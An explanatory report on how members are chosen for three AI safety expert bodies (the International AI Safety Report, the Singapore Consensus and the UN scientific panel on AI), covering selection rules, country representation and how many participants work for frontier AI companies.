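# Who Is Included in Expert Panels That Produce AI Safety Consensus Statements

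## What are AI safety consensus statements, and who chooses the people behind them?

An AI safety consensus statement is a document in which a named group of experts sets out findings or research priorities that it presents as broadly agreed. Several groups have published such documents since 2023, mostly for governments to use. AI research moves fast, much of it appears without peer review, and prominent researchers disagree in public about how dangerous the technology is. Ministers don't have time to sort this out, so they want to know what the experts agree on. Each statement tells them only what one selected group of experts agreed on.

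The organisers of an open letter circulate a finished text, and only people who agree with it sign. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and each signature on it counts as support for a pause. States sign intergovernmental declarations as a diplomatic act. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US and the UK refused to sign the joint declaration (Euronews, 2025). For a consensus statement, someone first assembles a group, then some of its members write a text, which is published as the view of the whole group. Because most members joined before the text was written, a reader cannot treat their names as signatures.

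The oldest of the three most important cases is the International AI Safety Report, which the UK commissioned after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second full edition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) contains a list of open research problems that participants discussed at a one-day meeting in April 2025. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list after a second meeting. The UN General Assembly created the newest body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published a preliminary report in July 2026.

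| Case | Convener | Size | Dates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | UK government, with Yoshua Bengio as chair | Over 100 experts, of whom 33 wrote the 2026 text | Interim version May 2024; full editions January 2025 and February 2026 | Review of research on what AI can do, its risks and how to manage them |
| Singapore Consensus | Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency | More than 100 participants at each meeting | Meetings April 2025 and May 2026; documents May 2025 and July 2026 | Priorities for technical safety research |
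| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 members | Appointed February 2026; preliminary report July 2026 | Assessment of opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain |

All three deal mainly with general-purpose AI, which can do many different kinds of task, either as it stands or after some adaptation. A chatbot that also writes software is a familiar example. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of AI that isn't general-purpose. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that these companies own much of the newest data on what the models can do and keep it private. This poses an awkward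 problem for anyone putting a panel together.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The International AI Safety Report has a section on it, and both Singapore documents list it as its own research area. The UN panel warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

### A chair who picks the writers

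The selection of people for the International AI Safety Report began with one government, the UK. As host of the Bletchley summit, it commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report, according to the UK government (2025), and gave him a secretariat inside its own AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who founded the research institute Mila and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

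The second link is Bengio, the chair. The rules for the first report, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give him final authority over its scope, writing group and content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints a group of senior advisers. The secretariat handles recruiting and may suggest writers, but he decides. The rules call for experts "across a breadth of views", which leaves the chair to judge how much breadth is enough.

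Governments take part through a separate Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit may nominate one member, as may a few international bodies. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, a membership list from July 2025, has places for 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies). Australia and the Philippines had not yet been matched with a named member. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries and no longer includes the United States.

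These government nominees advise the chair and have no say in choosing the writers. Under the 2024 rules, they meet at least twice per report, comment on drafts and see a near-final version. If they cannot agree, the chair decides. A nominee who objects can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix, as the Irish nominee did with the interim report of 2024. Those rules covered only the first report, but the panel's role has remained advisory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe its contribution to the 2026 edition as "technical feedback only" and say the writers incorporated reviewers' comments "where appropriate".

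Accounts differ on who made these rules. Pouget and colleagues write that the UK set them unilaterally and gave the chair full editorial control. The UK government says the chair and the advisory panel agreed on them. Both may be right, since a panel can accept rules it did not draft. Either way, the UK government chose one scientist as chair, and he chose the writers.

There is a decent argument for this approach. Pouget and colleagues, who criticise the process for involving only a few dozen mostly high-income countries, still recommend that independent scientists lead a yearly assessment of the most advanced systems. They argue that policymakers who take part in drafting tend to accept the findings more readily, but also slow the work down and may water it down. The drawback of this approach is that one person's view of who counts as an expert shapes the whole writing group.

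### A meeting without published criteria

Much less is public about how participants were chosen in Singapore. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's media and digital sector, organised the 2025 meeting. Its announcement, IMDA's *SCAI*, promised 50 "of the best global minds", but more than 100 people came. Song and colleagues describe how the text developed and list everyone who contributed, but they do not explain how the organisers picked the participants, and neither does the 2026 account. The event page for the second meeting, IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, has a notice that registration has closed, so some people may have applied for a place, but most were probably invited.

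How the planning committee is chosen is just as unclear, and it matters more because this small group chooses the scope and oversees the draft before other participants comment. In 2025 it had eight members: Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Tegan Maharaj and Yoshua Bengio of Mila. All eight stayed on in 2026, when the group was renamed the steering committee and grew to 14 members.

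According to the 2026 contributor list, three organisations supplied the secretariat: IMDA, the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. People from these organisations also held five of the seven writing coordinator posts and three of the 14 steering committee seats. The conveners of the meeting therefore also contributed to the text, which is fairly normal for a conference.

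### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN route is the longest and the best documented. Its rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution of 26 August 2025 that created the panel. It ran like this:

1. The UN opened a public call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.
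2. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, names them as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO.
3. Guterres proposed 40 names. The resolution told him to look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines and a balance of regions and of men and women, and to give "due consideration" to candidates whom member states had nominated. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees were ineligible.
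4. The General Assembly appointed the 40 by a vote in February 2026, for a term that runs to 11 February 2029, as Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, reports.
5. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs: Bengio, and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The resolution reserves one of these posts for a developed country and one for a developing country.

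About one in 65 applicants got a seat. UN offices effectively chose the members in the second and third steps. The Assembly received 40 names for 40 seats, so it could only accept or refuse the list. The selection criteria are public, but many different groups of 40 applicants could have met them.

Governments disagreed from the start about how much say they should have. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that the developing countries' negotiating bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. He had represented that bloc in AI negotiations at the UN, so his account comes from one side of the dispute. The phrase about due consideration looks like a compromise between the two positions. Oweke adds that governments could not agree on detailed working rules and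 adopted a vague resolution instead, so the panel has to write its own procedures.

The panel published its report three months after its first meeting. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel gave no threshold for consensus and did not explain how it chose its priorities. Without that explanation, they argued, readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because the members judged it important or because of who the members happened to be. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from someone hostile to the idea.) The objection also applies to the other two cases, and more strongly to Singapore, because the UN at least published its criteria for choosing people.

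### Who controls the wording

Someone listed as a contributor may have had final say over every sentence or may only have spent a day at a conference. The 2025 Singapore process shows how much contributors' roles can differ. According to Song and colleagues, the planning committee first prepared a consultation draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other documents about research priorities, some of them from frontier developers. All participants then commented on the draft in writing and in person, and it went through several rounds of revision.

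Eight people had already decided what the text was about before ordinary participants saw it. Participants could object to a paragraph or point out a missing topic, but persuading everyone to start again with a document about, say, labour rights or policy would presumably have been much harder.

Going by formal powers, the roles rank as follows, from most influence to least:

1. The chair, where there is one with final authority over scope and wording, as in the International AI Safety Report.
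2. The planning committee.
3. The writers. They select the evidence and phrase the findings, within a scope that someone else has usually fixed.
4. Advisers, including government nominees. They have a standing claim to the chair's attention, and nominees have had a right to record dissent.
5. Reviewers, who comment on a draft and have to hope that the writers agree.
6. Attendees, who may have sent pages of comments or none at all.

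The order is approximate in places. The 2026 Singapore document began as an update of the 2025 text, and the steering committee received the draft for feedback along with all the other participants. That puts the committee closer to the writers than it was in 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say the writing team for the 2026 International AI Safety Report "jointly had full discretion" under the chair's leadership, which sounds more collegial than the 2024 rules.

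The UN panel hardly fits the ladder. Its 40 members are joint authors, and the co-chairs, whose role is to facilitate, have no published power to overrule them. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing and answered to the panel on matters of substance. According to the United Nations, no UN body reviews or approves the findings. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line.

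Formal power is also only a rough guide to actual influence. A reviewer who finds a serious error may change a chapter more than a writer who accepts the first draft. Still, rank shows who had the opportunity to influence the text, and for most participants it is all an outsider can observe.

### Rules for counting

Every count of who took part depends on conventions, and careless ones produce impressive numbers that mean little. Four rules apply from here on.

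Each role should be counted separately. Song and colleagues list eight committee members, five writing coordinators and 106 individual contributors. Those 119 entries represent only 113 people, because all five coordinators are also listed as contributors and Max Tegmark appears three times. A bigger problem than double counting is that a single total combines different roles. The "over 100 experts" behind the 2026 International AI Safety Report include 33 writers (two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24), 24 senior advisers and the government nominees, so a country could be well represented in that total without having a single writer.

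A panel member's nationality can differ from their place of work. The UN panel lists a country beside each member's name, and two of the 40 appear under the United States. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big US technology companies, so at least two of those four must appear under another country. The Singapore lists give employers but not nationalities, and the statement that participants came from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026 could refer to either nationality or place of work.

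People change jobs and often hold several, so it is best to use the affiliation printed in the document. Tegmark is listed under MIT in the 2025 Singapore document and under the Future of Life Institute in the 2026 one. Stephen Casper, a writer on both projects, was listed at MIT in the February 2026 safety report and at Harvard in the Singapore document five months later. Bengio has three affiliations in the safety report and one in that Singapore document. The printed affiliation will miss second jobs and past employers, but it is at least the same for every reader who checks. The UN panel's member list doesn't give employers, so any count of them has to rely on other sources.

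Attendance does not imply endorsement, and the organisers mostly say so. The UN panel describes its report as a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The 2026 International AI Safety Report goes further, with a disclaimer that the text "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", any particular writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Read literally, this means no particular person has to agree with the report, although the chair remains responsible for all of it.

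Singapore's disclaimer is the narrowest. Song and colleagues write that the contributors' views "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations", which separates researchers from their employers but leaves open whether the researchers agree with the text. They say the document is meant to bring together points of broad consensus, and they describe rounds of comment but no vote or signing. IMDA officials nonetheless presented it in *Strengthening global AI safety* as the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts from 11 countries". That description may be accurate, but the alphabetical list of contributors would not distinguish someone who spent 26 April 2025 arguing against the draft from someone who agreed with all of it.

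## Which countries are represented, and what do government nominees do?

Governments on every inhabited continent have nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but two thirds of the people who wrote the 2026 edition work in the United States or the United Kingdom. The UN panel's 40 members represent 37 nationalities, but at least ten work outside the country listed for them. About four fifths of the contributors to the 2025 Singapore statement came from the US, the UK, China and Singapore.

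In the table below, nominees count towards the country that nominated them and UN members towards their country of nationality. Everyone else counts towards the country where their listed employer is based, which takes some judgement. Google DeepMind counts as British and the Future of Life Institute as American, though both have staff elsewhere. Independent researchers are not assigned a country. Different choices would change some figures by three or four.

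| Group | People | Countries | US | UK | China | Singapore | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report 2026, nominees | 32 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety report 2026, writers | 33 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety report 2026, senior advisers | 24 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| UN panel, members | 40 | 37 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
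| Singapore 2025, planning committee | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore 2025, contributors | 106 | 11 | 37 | 16 | 13 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Singapore 2026, steering committee | 14 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore 2026, contributors (approximate, except the organisers' figure for countries) | 94 | 13 | 22 | 6 | 14 | 23 | none clear | none clear |

### Most nominees are officials

The UK government's list of July 2025 gives job titles for the 31 people who then sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, the body of government nominees that advises the chair of the safety report. They sort roughly like this:

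- 19 officials, who work for a government, another public body or an intergovernmental organisation
- 7 academics or heads of research institutes, from Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea and Spain
- 2 company executives, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony (Japan) and José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel (Mexico)
- 3 who are hard to place: the president of an Indonesian body for AI research and industrial innovation, the managing director of Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the chair of an expert committee on AI development in Ukraine

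The South Korean entry lists Lee Kyoung Mu as technical adviser to the "Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", which is word for word the title of the Nigerian nominee, Olubunmi Ajala. This is almost certainly a copying error. Lee is a computer vision researcher at Seoul National University, so he counts as an academic here. Using the printed title instead would change the count to 20 officials and six academics.

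Government nominees hold very different jobs. Mona Nemer is Canada's chief science adviser, and Gill Jolly and Chris Johnson hold similar posts in New Zealand and British ministries. Ahmet Halit Hatip runs EU and foreign relations at Türkiye's industry ministry, and the American nominee, Abby Warren, was a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. A trade official or a government lawyer can be a useful reader of a document meant for governments, but the report's "over 100 AI experts" are not all AI researchers.

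The panel changed slightly before publication. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names 32 nominees in its author list, 28 of whom were already on the panel in July. Warren had left. Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, had taken the vacant Australian seat, according to the Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026). By elimination, the other three newcomers (Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght) must fill the seats of the Philippines, France and Ireland. Officials hold between 16 and 19 of the 32 places, depending on how those three are classed.

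### Nominees comment and promote

Nominees read a draft and send comments. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts first. A consolidated draft then went to the nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society groups. Kenya's nominee commented at the same stage as reviewers from Microsoft and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The writers had to consider all these comments but could reject any of them.

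Nominees have no veto, and they don't approve the text on behalf of their governments. The UK government's procedures for the first report included a right to put dissent on record. That right gives a determined nominee some leverage, since a chair would presumably rather revise a paragraph than print an objection to it.

Apart from their role in the drafting, nominees "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the July 2025 notice. The Australian page, for example, summarises the findings, names Zhu as the country's representative and lists four Australian organisations that contributed as reviewers. This duty may also explain why governments send so many officials. An official is better placed than a professor to get a minister to read the report, though the professor may well give better comments on a chapter about biological weapons.

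Organisers have sometimes made governments' role sound bigger than it was. In January 2025, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* credited the first edition to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries", along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. Governments had nominated only about a third of them. Song and colleagues called the same edition "backed by 33 governments", which matches the 30 countries plus the three international organisations. Governments do speak for themselves in the 2026 edition, in forewords by a British and an Indian minister.

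### Where the writers work

Of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition, 11 work for American institutions and 11 for British ones. Canada, France and Germany have two each, and the Netherlands and China have one each. The remaining three are two independent researchers and an employee of Telic Research, whose country is hard to determine. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing is the only writer whose employer is clearly outside Europe and North America.

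Twenty-three of the 29 countries that nominated advisers have no writer at a domestic institution. They include India, Japan, Brazil and all three African countries on the panel (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). The United States has a third of the writers but no nominee.

Roles further from the drafting include more countries. The senior advisers, whom the chair appoints, are a little more spread out. Two of the 24 work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one works in Brazil and one in Chile, but 11 have American employers and none has an African employer.

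Bengio and colleagues list employers, not nationalities, so some of the people at American and British universities may well be from other countries. The UK government commissioned the report, and nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at its AI Security Institute, so a large British share is to be expected. London, Oxford and Cambridge also have an unusual number of organisations that work on AI risk, and eight of the 11 writers based in Britain work at such organisations or at other bodies outside the universities. Two of them work at Forethought, a research group in Oxford.

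### The United States takes its name off

In July 2025 the US still had a nominee. Bengio said that the Americans gave feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 report and then declined to sign the final one. Perrigo (2026), in the TIME newsletter *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*, noted that this was the first time the US had not signed the report. The administration's reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it had just done with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

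The report lists the countries and organisations that nominated advisers, so calling them signatories is imprecise. The list includes China and the UK but not the US. A government that stays on the list gives the project some credibility but, given the report's disclaimer, has not accepted any particular finding.

The refusal probably changed the text very little. The Americans had already commented on drafts, the writers were free to ignore those comments, and a third of the writers work for American institutions. The bigger loss is that no one in the US government now has the job of promoting the findings to colleagues, in the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and several other frontier developers are based. Perrigo wrote that the American absence called the report's mission into question, which seems fair with regard to its influence on policy.

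### Forty UN members, 37 nationalities

China, Germany and the US reached the UN General Assembly's limit of two panel members per nationality, and 34 other countries have one member each, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Sorted by the UN's regional groups, the 40 seats look like this:

| UN regional group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the US, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 |
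| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

The limit keeps the countries with the most AI researchers from filling the panel. It also results in India having one member, the same number as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. Even so, the Western group has by far the most seats, though it contains only about 30 of the UN's 193 member states.

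Nationality is a weaker guide to where these people work. Ten members have their listed posts entirely in another country, and five of those ten are in the United States:

- Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal) and Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia), at Princeton
- Hoda Heidari (Iran), at Carnegie Mellon
- Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis), at Washington University in St. Louis
- Silvio Savarese (Italy), at Salesforce and Stanford

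The other five work in Austria, Canada, Kenya, Switzerland and the UK. Another four have ties to institutions in two countries. Maria Ressa, for instance, co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. Two more, Bilal Mateen of Pakistan and Maximilian Nickel of Germany, work for organisations with American headquarters, but their entries don't give a location. The total is therefore between ten and 16.

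Counting members by workplace raises the US count from two to at least seven. It also lowers the African count, because three of the eight African members hold posts only in North America or Europe. Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached the matching limit of two members per affiliation.

Whether this is a problem depends on what a seat is meant to achieve. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know a lot about what AI means for Senegal, and her salary does not depend on its government. But her colleagues, her students and probably most of her funding are American. A researcher at Makerere University in Uganda, such as Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, deals with local conditions every day. The selection rules treat the two as equivalent. Even when members are counted by workplace, the panel is much less concentrated in the US and the UK than the safety report's writing group. Between nine and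 12 of the panel's 40 members work in those two countries, compared with 22 of the report's 33 writers.

### The vote on the panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the US asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the US and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and the European allies of the US voted in favour.

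The United States objected mostly to the panel's existence. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two further objections. The US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and it disliked "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

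The complaint about transparency has some merit, because the UN did not publish its reasons for choosing these 40 people over the other 2,560 or so. The same complaint would apply at least as well to the writing group of the safety report, yet the US had been willing to comment on early drafts of that report. The membership gives less support to the worry about authoritarian influence, since China has two members, the same as the US, and the Iranian member teaches in Pittsburgh. Governments also cede no authority to the panel, which only writes assessments and, under the resolution, cannot make them prescriptive.

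Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that there was a vote at all and asked for developing countries to be fairly included in shaping AI governance. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI, as a "core issue". The founding resolution gave China a basis for this, since it says the panel's work is supposed to inform such efforts. Iran made a similar appeal. These requests about the content of future reports came from governments that had just voted for a panel meant to be independent of them.

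The UK's representative urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Five months later, one of the main complaints about the preliminary report was the lack of a published threshold for consensus.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject his alone. The Ukrainian representative saw a potential conflict of interest in his links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank (Sberbank). Neznamov is the bank's managing director for "Human-Centric AI", although the UN's summary of the speech might suggest that he runs the whole bank. He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The resolution requires members to keep disclosing such interests after their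 appointment, but disclosure does not settle whether someone in his position can write freely about, for example, state use of AI.

The US has not boycotted the process since then. An adviser from the White House science office spoke at the July 2026 meeting in Geneva where the panel presented its report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. She talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

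### Who came to Singapore

Sorting the 2025 contributors by employer gives 11 countries. The organisers also counted 11, so they were probably counting workplaces. Their count for 2026 was 13. In 2025, the US supplied 37 of the 106 contributors, Singapore 20, the UK 16, China 13 and Canada six. France had three, Japan and South Korea two each, and Australia, Chile and the Netherlands one each. The other four came from the EU's AI Office, the OECD and two organisations that are hard to assign to a country.

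Singapore supplied a fifth of the contributors in 2025, which is a lot for a country of about six million people, although a host always finds it easier to fill seats. Eight of its 20 contributors worked for government ministries or agencies. In 2026 Singapore's share rose to about a quarter, and it matched or overtook the US, whose share fell from about 35% to somewhere above 20%. Singapore's share in 2025 was highest among the writing coordinators, where its media regulator, IMDA, held two of the five posts. This host advantage looks fairly ordinary compared with the safety report, where the UK supplied a third of the writers.

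China's representation grew more on the committee that oversees the draft than among the contributors. Its share of contributors rose from 12% to about 15%, with more company staff among them in 2026. On the committee, institutions in China went from two of eight seats to five of 14. The other nine seats are held by people at institutions in the US (four), Singapore (three) and Canada (two). American and Chinese researchers have few places to meet on this topic, so bringing them together on the committee is a real achievement, and perhaps the best argument for holding the meeting in Singapore. It also means that people at institutions in four countries decide what goes into a document about global priorities.

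Going by the printed affiliations, no American participant was from the federal government in either year. The only American public official in 2025 worked for New York City. The AI safety institutes of the UK, Japan and South Korea sent people both times, as did the EU's AI Office.

Africa and most of Latin America are missing. The 2025 list has no African institution, and its only Latin American link is Nayat Sanchez-Pi, who works for the Chilean branch of Inria, a French research institute, and for a French-Chilean AI centre. No institution on the 2026 list is clearly from either region, though a few small organisations, such as Action Lab, are hard to place. India first appeared in 2026, with an official from its IT ministry and a researcher from Digital Futures Lab.

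Most technical safety research takes place in a few countries, which explains the large American and Chinese presence at the Singapore meeting better than it explains the absence of African participants. The UN found eight African members for a panel of 40, and at least three of them lead AI research groups or teach computer science in Africa. The panel's remit is wider than technical safety, so not all eight would have suited the Singapore meeting, but a conference with more than 100 places had room for some of them.

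## How many participants work for companies that build frontier AI?

Going by printed affiliations, none of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report works for a frontier developer. About a tenth of the contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus worked for one. The UN panel has only three members from such companies, but they are full authors of its report. No frontier developer's employee is a full author in the other two projects.

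The table below leaves out firms that only sell, test or advise on AI. The 2026 Singapore figures are minimums. The four Chinese companies have their own row because it is debatable whether they count as frontier developers, although they all train general-purpose models.

| Company | Safety report 2026 | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | reviewer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
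| Google DeepMind | reviewer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | reviewer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | reviewer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | not listed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei | not listed | 0 | 1 each | 0 |
| Total | | 11 | 10 | 3 |

### Eighteen companies reviewed the safety report

Companies took part in the safety report as reviewers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues thank 18 of them, including five frontier developers, IBM, Deloitte and smaller firms such as Digital Umuganda from Rwanda. None of the 18 is Chinese. The report names the companies but not the employees, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's comments came from one policy officer or a dozen researchers.

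No frontier developer is listed as the employer of any of the 24 senior advisers, or of any government nominee on the UK government's July 2025 list. The UK government's rules for the first report did not bar company staff from writing it, so their absence in 2026 reflects the chair's choices, or perhaps who accepted an invitation.

Printed affiliations do not show every tie to these companies. The safety report lists its 71 informal reviewers without their employers, and one of them, James Manyika, is a senior executive at Google. Printed affiliations also leave out past jobs and board seats. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the report, worked at Google until 2023. Zico Kolter contributed in Singapore in 2025 as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, but he had joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Counting him would raise the 2025 total to 12.

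### Singapore had fewer Americans and more Chinese

The six American-owned companies supplied 11 of the 106 contributors to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* and at least six of about 94 in 2026. Google DeepMind accounts for most of the drop. xAI had no contributors in 2026, but its only contributor in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, took part again under his other affiliation, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that he runs.

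The share stayed at about a tenth with the four Chinese companies included. Another eight contributors in 2025 and at least nine in 2026 worked for other businesses, such as Scale AI, which sells training data, and the testing firm Resaro.

Some organisations that train large models are not companies. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute with its own family of models, had four contributors in 2026, and its director, Zhou Bowen, sat on the steering committee. None of the ten companies in the table had anyone on that committee or among the writing coordinators in either year.

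The industry as a whole was represented, however, by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole was one of the 106 contributors in 2025. In 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list him among the 14 members of the steering committee, where he took one of six new seats.

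With one vote in 14, he can't decide much, but the change matters because his organisation represents several competing developers and he now helps oversee a document about what those developers should research. The organisers may have wanted him there because the 2026 meeting also produced a companion report on AI agents that drew on frontier developers' own practices.

### The UN panel's company members

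Oweke's four panel members with main jobs at big US technology companies are easy to identify from the United Nations' biographies:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Ethiopia) leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral (France) leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind and lives in Paris.
- Maximilian Nickel (Germany) is a research director at Meta, where he works on alignment and the democratic governance of frontier AI.
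- Silvio Savarese (Italy) is chief scientist at Salesforce, a business software company.

Three of the 40 participants work for companies that build frontier AI, or four if Salesforce is included, though most definitions exclude it. None of the four is on the panel as an American, so a count by nationality would miss the US companies.

Two more members work for companies based elsewhere. Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, which develops its own language models. Ukraine objected to his ties to the bank. Román Orús of Spain co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Several others run or co-founded smaller businesses, including Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde, chief executive of CoastGIS, and Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, a co-founder of Lelapa AI. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but has directed Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, since 2023.

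No panel member currently works for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or a Chinese developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. This is an odd selection if company staff are included for their knowledge of the most advanced systems. Only Nickel's biography mentions frontier AI. Tadesse's lab builds applications with governments and charities. That work is useful for a panel that also covers the benefits of AI, but it probably gives him little insight into how Microsoft tests a new model.

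The UN General Assembly's resolution allowed employees of the companies whose products the panel assesses to serve on it, though it barred UN employees. It also limited the panel to two members per affiliation, and no company has reached that limit.

### What company staff know, and what they want

Developers often test a model for months before the public hears about it, and their staff know which safeguards failed in testing. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information" about capabilities and risks. They add that these professionals may share more of it if a panel consults them regularly.

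An employee who joins a panel still has to keep her employer's secrets, which limits what she can contribute. In Davies's *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Max Tegmark, who helped to organise the 2025 Singapore meeting, says that the companies wanted to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce". He meant this as good news, and it probably is for diplomacy. But the secrets presumably include results from unreleased models, which outside experts lack.

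Company staff can also tell a panel whether a measure would work in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The 2025 Singapore document highlights research that competing developers might share because it gives none of them much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety. Identifying such research is hard without asking the developers what they would share. But a developer also has a reason to call an expensive measure unworkable, and outsiders without its data will struggle to check that claim.

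Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so a large part of the problem is getting companies to use them. Developers may be more willing to follow priorities that their own researchers helped to write. But contributors in Singapore took part as individuals, and sending one or two researchers to a meeting doesn't commit a company to anything.

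However, company staff also have an interest in which measures a panel agrees on. Governments can require a safeguard that the panel agrees works, but a legal requirement will probably have to wait if the panel describes the same safeguard as an open research problem. This interest matters even when employees are honest, because someone who works on a product every day will see the difficulties of changing it, and her salary and shares may depend on its success.

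The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wants no one with company ties on the expert panel created by the EU's AI Act. The law requires the panel's members to be independent of every AI provider. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the European Commission, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan urged the Commission to apply this requirement strictly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." Experts with conflicts could still join a separate advisory forum.

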